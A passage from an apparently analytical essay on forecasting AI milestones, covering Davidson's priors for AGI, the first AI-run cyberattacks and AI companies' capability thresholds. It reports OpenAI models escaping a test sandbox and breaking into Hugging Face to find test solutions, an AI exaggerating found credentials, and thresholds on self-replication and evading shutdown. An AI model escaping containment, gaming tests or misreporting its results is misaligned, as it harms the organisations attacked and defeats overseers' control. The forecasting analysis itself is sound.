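This assumption is hard to accept for AI because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a randomly chosen researcher who wonders about AGI probably lives late in the period. We could count the wait in researcher-years instead, but unlike switching from years to months, this greatly changes the forecast, so we have to choose which measure to use. In calendar years, the formula gives an even chance that AGI takes at least another 64 years. In researcher-years, it gives an even chance that AGI arrives before the total amount of research doubles, which takes less than seven years if that total grows by 11% a year.

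Sevilla and Erdil also explain when to leave out the first success. Their example is pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If nobody knows how far back the records would reveal such a pandemic, the observation period has to start with that plague. The period is then certain to include at least one pandemic, whatever the hazard, so they subtract that one from the count.

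How the start of the record is chosen can make a large difference. When they wrote, Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or above had happened about seven years earlier, and 7.5 years remained until 2030. Starting the record at that earthquake gives a 52% chance of another by 2030. If someone had chosen a seven-year window in advance and seen one earthquake in it, the chance would be 77%.

### Starting from a lower chance

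Davidson keeps Laplace's constant but unknown chance per trial and replaces the prior. The new prior is a beta distribution, which works like a stock of imaginary trials. Suppose it contains v successes and enough failures to make the chance of success on the first real trial 1/N. The stock then holds vN trials in total. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is v/(vN + n), or

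1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson calls 1/N the first-trial probability and v the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. The forecaster must also choose what counts as a trial and when to start counting.

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson estimates it by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements, and considers all four comparisons fairly weak.

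| Comparison | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic |
| Important technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Few of them are likely to arrive in any one decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
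| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians resolved them | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first comparison the most relevant, but its eleven examples are a truncated sample, so the median of 75 years is probably too short. Davidson tries to correct for this in the 1/300 estimate, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. The conjectures provide the best data, but solving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate.

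With one virtual success, the chance of no arrival in the next m trials is (N−1+n)/(N−1+n+m). The table uses this formula with yearly trials from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Even chance of AGI, as judged in 1956, by | Chance for 2021, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 2005 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
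| 1/1000 | 2955 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

In the row for 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth. Someone who expected the task to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. A very low forecast has to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

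The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/150 with one, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 too large, because fifty failures are not surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. Ten virtual successes would make sense only for someone who already knew fairly precisely how hard AGI was. Davidson prefers a value between a half and one, and at a first-trial probability of 1/300 the forecast stays between 3.6% and 4.2% across that range.

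The start date also matters little unless it is very early. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.22%, but this counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. If we weight each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3%.

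### Years, researchers and computing power

Calendar years take no account of how much research people do in them. Davidson's second clock counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. This choice follows from a common economic model of research, in which the level of technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders new work. If φ is below 1, dividing by A^φ and integrating shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes that each such step in technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

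If every researcher-year counted as one trial and the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, the yearly chance of success would, oddly, stay just as high even after a thousand years of failure. If each fixed percentage increase in research counts as a trial instead, steady growth gives the same number of trials every year. AI then accumulates trials faster than the typical field only if AI research grows faster.

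AI research has grown faster than research in a typical field. The effective number of researchers in the United States rose by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years without human-level AI then count as about 160 typical years, and the next 16 as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

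Davidson's third clock uses the computing power that went into the largest AI system so far, again counted in 1% increases. Davidson therefore has to convert growth in computing into growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about five and a half doublings of efficiency. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so Davidson treats five doublings of computing as equal to one doubling of research.

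The count starts with the computing a dollar could buy in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost about $4.6 million to train. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion over that time. Davidson assumes the price will fall another hundredfold by 2036 and considers two budgets for the largest training run that year. The next table converts these assumptions into years of research in a typical field.

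| Clock | Typical years, 1956–2020 | Typical years, 2020–2036 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | about 160 | about 40 | 8% |
| Computing, $100 million budget in 2036 | about 190 | about 37 | 7% |
| Computing, $100 billion budget in 2036 | about 190 | about 70 | 13% |

Counting more trials per year adds past failures as well as future chances. Under the time-invariant rule the two effects cancel exactly, because the forecast depends only on the ratio t/T. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the extra failures lower the forecast only a little, so the extra chances raise it overall.

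Davidson's central estimate for the computing clock is 15%, higher than either figure in the table, because it also includes three calculations based on biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computing as a human brain does in thirty years, roughly 10²⁴ operations. Another assumes an even chance by the time a run uses as much as the nervous systems of all animals did throughout evolution, estimated at 10⁴¹ operations. Davidson uses these hypotheses as rough guides and does not literally believe them. The evolutionary figure is also subject to the selection effect described in the previous section.

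Two of the biological calculations count trials only from when training runs reached about 10²¹ operations, which is very recent. This leaves out nearly all the failed trials and raises the forecast, so the increase from 4% to 15% comes partly from faster growth and partly from the later start.

### The central estimate of 8%

Davidson combines the clocks by giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. These weights must then be updated for the failures. For example, suppose someone initially gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100. The higher value made AGI by 2020 very likely, so its weight falls from 50% to 17% after 64 failures. Davidson applies the same correction to the clocks and gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

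The low estimate, 1%, uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out the computing clock and assumes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate, 18%, uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, fast growth and mostly late start dates. Davidson stresses that the inputs are highly subjective. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) converts the central estimate into dates, with the chance of AGI reaching 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

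### Is research a series of independent trials?

Davidson's basic model gives the first year the highest chance of producing AGI, even though nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because the necessary tools and ideas did not exist. Each later failure lowers the estimate, so when time is measured in calendar years, the yearly chance falls until AGI arrives. This seems backwards for a field in which research builds on earlier research.

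One of Davidson's three replies is to start counting time later, once success has become possible. This helps only partly, because the chance of success would rise gradually instead of jumping from zero.

Another approach is to model the stages explicitly. If AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and the chance of finishing within a century stays the same, the yearly chance starts close to zero, rises for several decades and then slowly falls. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises because requiring more achievements moves probability from the earliest years to later ones. Models in which the steps must come in a fixed order give yearly chances within about a factor of two of the original model's after fifty years.

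Finally, Davidson argues that the method doesn't need the trials. It amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, and one could adopt that distribution directly. Any other reasonable distribution with the same initial view of the difficulty, the same response to failure and the same forecasts of effort should give an answer within a factor of two. Davidson admits that this argument is not conclusive, and makes an exception for approaches that single out 2020 to 2036 as an unusually likely or unlikely period for AGI to arrive.

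These replies deal well with the unrealistic forecast for 1957. But the models with stages agree with the simple one only because they assume nothing about how many stages remain. If we knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years, and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, compared with 20% for one. Having already completed 997 others wouldn't change this, because the model assumes that success on one achievement is no evidence about the rest. Knowing how many stages remain can therefore change the forecast far more than replacing independent trials with stages does.

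### The forecasts of 2026

Davidson calculated that the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, partly because less time would remain. The time-invariant rule, applied at the end of 2026 after about 70 years without AGI, gives a 4% chance of AGI within three years and a 50% chance by 2096.

People close to the field now expect human-level AI much sooner. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in 2026. Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-invariant rule, is more cautious, but his view is still far from the rule's answer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) covers a debate between Erdil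 and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about whether AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI progress.

| Forecast | Event | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant rule, end of 2026 | AGI | 4% within three years; even chance by 2096 |
| Davidson's central estimate, given no AGI by 2025 | AGI | 4.6% by 2036 |
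| Erdil | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |

The difference between the events does not explain the gap. Being better than every human expert is a higher bar than Davidson's AGI, yet Erdil gives it a 20% chance in about two years.

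Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

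Some of the errors were very large. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September 2026.

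Forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reviewed their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

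Todd's evidence is weaker than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because many of the misses share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters did not know whether the faster pace would last. Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the new trend had faded, many of these forecasts would have predicted too much progress. The results also concern tests, revenue and particular problems, so they do not show that forecasts of AGI arriving soon are right.

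They also don't refute Davidson's 8%. A single outcome will not settle which method was better. If AGI arrives by 2036, that will favour a 50% forecast over an 8% one by about 6 to 1. If it doesn't, that will favour the 8% forecast by about 1.8 to 1.

Davidson's method leaves out progress short of AGI. It uses only the effort spent on AI research and the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, so a year in which AI solves a Millennium Prize problem counts as another failed trial and lowers the estimate as much as a year with no progress. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and in 2021 thought that this evidence would lower the near-term forecast, because AI systems were still far from AGI. By 2026, such evidence was raising near-term forecasts instead. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes changing from expecting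 superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" to expecting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, after watching AI's progress in areas such as mathematics, where answers can be checked.

To raise Davidson's 4.6% probability of AGI by 2036 to 50%, recent progress would have to be about 21 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

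## The first AI-run cyberattack

AI systems can now run much of a cyberattack with little human help, a capability that researchers had listed as dangerous. Unlike human-level AI, this capability has an agreed arrival date. The first well-documented case dates from September 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models widely available. That gap suggests a rate of about one arrival every three years, but the truncated model from the stork example gives a best estimate of zero.

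### Which attack came first

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

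Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for between one and four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The AI sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

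Nobody ordered the second attack, which happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped from a test environment with no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Forlini (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports that the AI took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An investigation by the evaluation group METR, quoted by Simon Willison, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

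The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. When Hugging Face published this on 16 July, it did not know whose models were responsible for the attack. OpenAI said five days later that they were its own.

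Both attacks have been called firsts. Anthropic believes its case is the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out at scale largely without human intervention. Hugging Face described the July break-in as driven "end to end" by AI agents, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving an attack. In November 2026, Google announced another attack, which its analysts believe was the first to run without a human at any stage, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The analysts seem not to have counted the Hugging Face break-in, perhaps because no attacker had started it.

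The onset therefore depends on the definition. It is September 2025 if people may approve the main steps, and July 2026 if AI has to run the whole break-in. If a deliberate attacker also has to be behind the break-in, the onset is sometime before mid-November 2026.

Even with a fixed definition, each date is only the latest possible date for the onset. Anthropic can see how people use its own models but not other companies' models, so it could have missed an earlier campaign that used one of those. The ability itself is older still, because the spying campaign also required a willing attacker, and the Hugging Face break-in happened only when OpenAI ran that particular test.

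### A best estimate of zero

The table shows where the two attacks fall in the observation window on four clocks, each ending on 5 December 2026. The last clock starts with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out.

| Clock starts with | Wait until September 2025 | Window so far | t/T, 2025 attack | t/T, 2026 attack | Estimate from the 2025 attack rises above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
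| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 69.2 years | 70.5 years | 0.98 | 0.99 | Late 2094 |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | 5.3 years | 6.5 years | 0.81 | 0.94 | Around the start of 2031 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2.8 years | 4.0 years | 0.70 | 0.90 | Mid-2028 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 0.67 | 0.89 | March 2028 |

All eight positions are past the midpoint, so by the midpoint rule the best-fitting hazard is zero whichever attack and clock we choose.

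The last column shows when this would change if nothing else happened. On the ChatGPT clock, the 2025 attack came after 2.8 years, so it will fall in the first half of the window once the window exceeds 5.6 years. From mid-2028 the best estimate would be above zero, and it would keep rising as the window grew, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the attack.

The evidence for a hazard of zero is weak. On the ChatGPT clock, the truncated likelihood is only 1.4 times as high for a hazard approaching zero as for one of 0.36 a year, or one arrival every 2.8 years. The estimate is also wrong for a more basic reason. People are asking about the attack because it happened recently.

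The truncated model assumes that the length of the window doesn't depend on when the event arrives. This was true of the stork, because the club kept its logbook for twenty years regardless of when the stork arrived. If news of an attack prompts people to do the calculation, the arrival determines when the window ends. An event that took 2.8 years to arrive will be in the second half of the window for anyone who does the calculation within the next 2.8 years.

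Suppose a capability has a true hazard of 0.5 a year, so the average wait is two years. An analyst who always does the calculation one month after the observation window opens will get an estimate of zero 96% of the time, because the capability will not have arrived yet. An analyst who always waits fifteen months will get zero 54% of the time. Both are analysing the same capability, and the longer delay gives a higher estimate on average only because it makes the window longer.

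If someone will do the calculation a fixed time after the arrival, however long the arrival takes, then no arrival time is excluded from the sample. The likelihood λe^(−λt) therefore needs no correction, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is 1/t, or 0.36 a year.

It is also possible that people discuss only recent arrivals. If they lose interest in an attack after eighteen months, the likelihood should be conditional on an arrival within the past eighteen months. Because the hazard is constant, the time before that drops out of the formula. The attack then counts as arriving about three months into an eighteen-month window, and the best-fitting hazard is 3.5 a year. If people lose interest after two years, the best-fitting hazard is 0.7 a year, and after two and a half years, it is zero. With this kind of selection, we can learn almost nothing from the date about how long the capability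 took to arrive.

### Would anyone have studied it otherwise?

We should drop the correction for truncation if people would have studied AI-run cyberattacks even if none had happened.

There is good evidence that people were watching for such an attack. Researchers had already named offensive cyber skills as a dangerous capability in 2023, and Hugging Face noted that the break-in matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Google was also reporting that it had not seen such attacks. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) covers an April statement that mass attacks run entirely by AI agents had not yet been widely observed. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that Google had still not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

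RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a forecasting question on whether such an attack would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. It opened in December 2025 and drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. It was due to close on 1 July whether or not an attack had happened, so a non-arrival would also be recorded. The question requires a more serious attack than either of the two here, but a wait measured from it would need no correction.

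The case for dropping the correction is less clear for the exact threshold. Nobody in 2022 had said to watch for a campaign in which AI did at least 80% of the tactical work. Anthropic had already found criminals using Claude for intrusions in June 2025, but people were still directing those operations. If the September campaign had never been discovered, somebody might have called a less automated attack the first. People who choose a threshold afterwards are likely to choose one that has just been crossed, which makes the wait look shorter than it would with a threshold fixed in advance.

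Still, people had listed the general ability before it arrived and had reported its absence, so AI-run cyberattacks are more like the stork the club member had listed than the one the visitor found in the logbook. The next table uses the 2025 attack to show how much the correction matters on the ChatGPT clock.

| Likelihood | Prior | 5% bound on the yearly hazard | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated in December 2026 | Log-uniform, floor of 0.001 a year | 0.0014 | 0.57 |
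| Truncated in December 2026 | Uniform | 0.036 | 1.6 |
| No truncation | Log-uniform | 0.018 | 1.1 |
| No truncation | Uniform | 0.13 | 1.7 |

Dropping the correction raises the lower bound on the rate under the log-uniform prior from once in about 700 years to once in 55, and this bound no longer depends on the prior's floor. The upper bounds change less. Even without the correction, the range across the two priors is almost a hundredfold, from one arrival in 55 years to 1.7 a year.

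The bounds in the last two rows are inversely proportional to the wait. Using the Hugging Face break-in as the onset lowers them by a little under a quarter. Measuring the wait from GPT-3 roughly halves them, and measuring it from 1956 divides them by 25, so the choice of start date matters far more than the dispute over which attack came first. The upper bounds also depend on no earlier attack having gone unnoticed.

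### More attacks of the same kind

A hazard estimated from a first arrival does not predict how often attacks will happen once the ability exists, because other attackers can then copy the method.

In September 2025, the log-uniform prior would have given a 70% chance of no second attack by now and a 0.3% chance of five or more. The uniform prior would have given 48% and 1%. Since then there have been far more reports of attacks in which AI did much of the work. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, November 2026) covers the first five attacks using AI agents that Switzerland has confirmed, four of which succeeded. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers who now act as "AI agent babysitters".

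The most complete count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. The site, which Miessler (2026) introduces in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, separates attacks where AI only assisted people from those where it did at least part of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did part or all of the attack | Share |
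|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

If the 92 attacks in the third column had come independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in the first two years would have been about one in 10²⁹. Some of the growth surely comes from people looking harder. The site warns that it counts only what people noticed and wrote up, and half of its entries lack its highest grade of evidence. But a general increase in reporting would not explain why the share in the last column rose. Reporting could explain that rise only if investigators had become more interested in autonomous attacks in particular, or better at recognising them.

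The rate has probably risen, because models have improved and attackers can get much of the other software they need for free. Miessler lists 154 open-source programs that turn AI models into hacking agents. Anthropic found that the 2025 campaign relied mostly on standard security tools, with custom software to coordinate them, and warned that less experienced groups could now attempt similar attacks. OpenAI also expects incidents like the one at Hugging Face to become more common.

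### The same ability at another developer

A first-arrival rate is better suited to predicting when another company's models will reach the same ability. Suppose that each developer's models have the same constant hazard and that their waits are independent. Suppose also that OpenAI's models had gone 2.8 years without such an attack when Anthropic detected the spying campaign. Those 2.8 years are a censored wait, like the wait for the second bird on the club member's list. The chance of a case involving OpenAI's models within the next ten months would have been 13% under the log-uniform prior and 24% under the uniform one. The Hugging Face break-in came just under ten months after Anthropic's detection.

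This is somewhat sooner than expected under the model, but not by enough to reject it. The model's weakest part is probably its assumption that the waits are independent. The leading developers use similar methods and hardware, so an ability that appears in one company's models is likely to appear in its rivals' models soon afterwards. Anthropic suspected that its findings applied to the most advanced models generally. If that is right, OpenAI's models may already have had much the same ability in September 2025, and the ten months may mostly reflect how long it took for a suitable test to go wrong.

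The two events also required different levels of skill. People made the main decisions in the spying campaign, while OpenAI's models planned and carried out a break-in by themselves. One of those models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. To use the gap between companies, a forecaster would need to give each company's models the same test, with the same safeguards removed, and record when each company's models first passed it.

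### A different capability

Using the same rate for another dangerous capability, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon, requires the much stronger assumption that the two capabilities have similar hazards. Hacking requires only software, while making a biological weapon also involves laboratory work. A hacking agent can try thousands of approaches in a few days and discard those that fail, as the agents did at Hugging Face. Biological experiments are slower and more expensive, and their results are harder to check.

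Examples that seem to support a shared rate are easy to find, but they don't test it fairly, because they come only from capabilities that have already arrived. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company caught an attacker with a working exploit for an unknown software flaw that it believes AI had helped to develop. That was in May 2026, eight months after the spying campaign. The log-uniform prior gave an even chance of a new capability within 2.8 years, so the exploit fits the forecast. A fair test would also count the capabilities that people were watching for in September 2025 and have not yet seen. The exploit is also another cyber ability, so its early arrival is little guide to when dangerous biological capabilities will arrive.

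Forecasters who study biological risks do not usually assume a constant hazard. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how this chance would change if language models passed particular tests or governments and companies adopted particular safeguards. The hazard then depends on what AI can do, so a forecaster can revise the estimate as soon as a model passes a test, without waiting for an epidemic.

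### Forecasts of major harm

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers major harm of any kind from AI. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both the experts and the superforecasters gave a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and a one in two chance that it comes by 2035.

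Multiplying these figures gives the chances below, which are approximate because the product of two medians need not be the median of anyone's forecast. The last column gives the constant hazard that would produce the 2050 figure, counting from the survey in May and June 2026.

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 | Equivalent constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% | 0.039 a year |
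| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% | 0.049 a year |
| Public | not given | not given | 35% | 0.018 a year |

A constant hazard fits the experts' forecasts fairly well. At 0.039 a year, the chance of a major event would be 20% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. The experts expect only slightly less risk in the first few years than a constant hazard would imply.

These hazards are much lower than the best estimate of 0.36 a year from the spying campaign. The probability that the hazard for a new capability is below 0.04 a year is only 11% under the log-uniform prior without truncation, and less than 1% under the uniform prior. The estimates are compatible because a capability can arrive without causing harm on that scale. Neither attack came close to the institute's threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so a single event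 would have to do almost five times as much damage to qualify on cost alone.

If capabilities did arrive at 0.36 a year, and about one in nine soon led to a major harm, the rate of harm would match the experts' forecast. The record so far doesn't support that ratio or any other. Old capabilities could also cause major harm, through cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, the two sources of a major event that the forecasters expected most often.

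We could instead estimate the hazard of major harm from the fact that forecasters still treated such an event as being in the future when they were surveyed. With no events in the 3.5 years since ChatGPT, Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule gives a 73% chance of one by the end of 2035. If we count from 1956 instead, it gives 12%. The experts' 31% lies between the two, but these estimates are too far apart for us to judge whether the experts are right.

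The experts had more evidence than the absence of an event. They gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. By 2030, the chances were 0.08% and 1%. They also expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. These losses are reported every year, so people can check the forecast against them long before a major event happens.

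There is little reason to trust one expert group's figure over the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts made by 169 people in 2022 and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The newer survey closed on 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in began, so neither group could take the attack into account.

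## Capability thresholds that AI companies named in advance

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards if future models acquired them. Nobody knew then which ability would arrive first, or whether any would. An analyst who starts from these lists can therefore include waiting times for abilities that have not yet arrived as well as for those that have.

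### The lists

Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, defined as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. Anthropic also guessed at three markers of level 4, while warning that it was too early to define that level with any confidence: AI becomes the main source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks, a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, and a model is so useful for AI research that stealing it would give a malicious developer a massive boost.

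OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded models from Low to Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that was still High after safeguards, or continue developing one that was still Critical. In cybersecurity, a model was High if it could carry out a whole operation by itself from a detailed strategy, and Critical if it could also devise the strategy against a well-defended target.

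Google DeepMind announced its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). The framework names seven "critical capability levels". Two concern helping amateurs and experts with biological weapons, and two concern cyberattacks. Another is a model's ability to acquire resources and run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The last two are speeding up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms, and automating it entirely.

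The next table covers the thresholds on Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists up to 5 December 2026. An arrival means the company declared the threshold met or applied the safeguards that go with it. The last column adds up the years each threshold stood without an arrival.

| Capability | Named by | Treated as reached | Threshold-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse | Anthropic, September 2023 | May 2025 | 1.7 |
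| Self-replication, in the lab and in the real world (two thresholds) | Anthropic, September 2023 | Dropped as a threshold in October 2024 | 2.1 |
| AI as the main security risk in a major area | Anthropic, September 2023 | Still waiting | 3.2 |
| Autonomous AI research | Anthropic, September 2023 | November 2026 | 3.1 |
| Weapons of mass destruction, High | OpenAI, December 2023 | July 2025 | 1.6 |
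| Cybersecurity, High | OpenAI, December 2023 | February 2026 | 2.1 |
| Autonomy, High | OpenAI, December 2023 | Still waiting | 3.0 |
| Persuasion, High and Critical (two thresholds) | OpenAI, December 2023 | Dropped in April 2025 | 2.7 |
| Cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, Critical (three thresholds) | OpenAI, December 2023 | Still waiting | 8.9 |

That makes four arrivals among thirteen thresholds, in 28.4 threshold-years.

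The table includes all three of Anthropic's guesses because one of them has arrived, and counting only that one would bring back the selection effect that the lists are supposed to avoid. For the same reason, the table leaves out thresholds that the companies added later, since a company may add a threshold when it sees its models getting close. Google DeepMind designs its tests so that a model passes them some time before it reaches the level, so passing a test does not count as an arrival. Its seven levels are added back below as a check.

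Four is a minimum, because companies publish these decisions in technical documents about particular models, or even in financial filings, where an analyst can easily miss one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found Anthropic's November decision in a securities filing but no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Four arrivals in 28 threshold-years

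Suppose that all thirteen thresholds share one constant hazard λ. As with the stork, a wait that ends after t years contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and a censored one contributes e^(−λt). If there are d arrivals, and the waits add up to E threshold-years whether or not they ended in an arrival, the product is

λ^d × e^(−λE)

The log-uniform prior again cancels one factor of λ, so the posterior is proportional to λ^(d−1)e^(−λE). This is a gamma distribution with shape d, rate E and mean d/E. With a single arrival at time t, it reduces to te^(−λt), the same posterior as for the club member who had listed the stork in advance. The posterior doesn't require a lower limit on λ as long as at least one capability has arrived.

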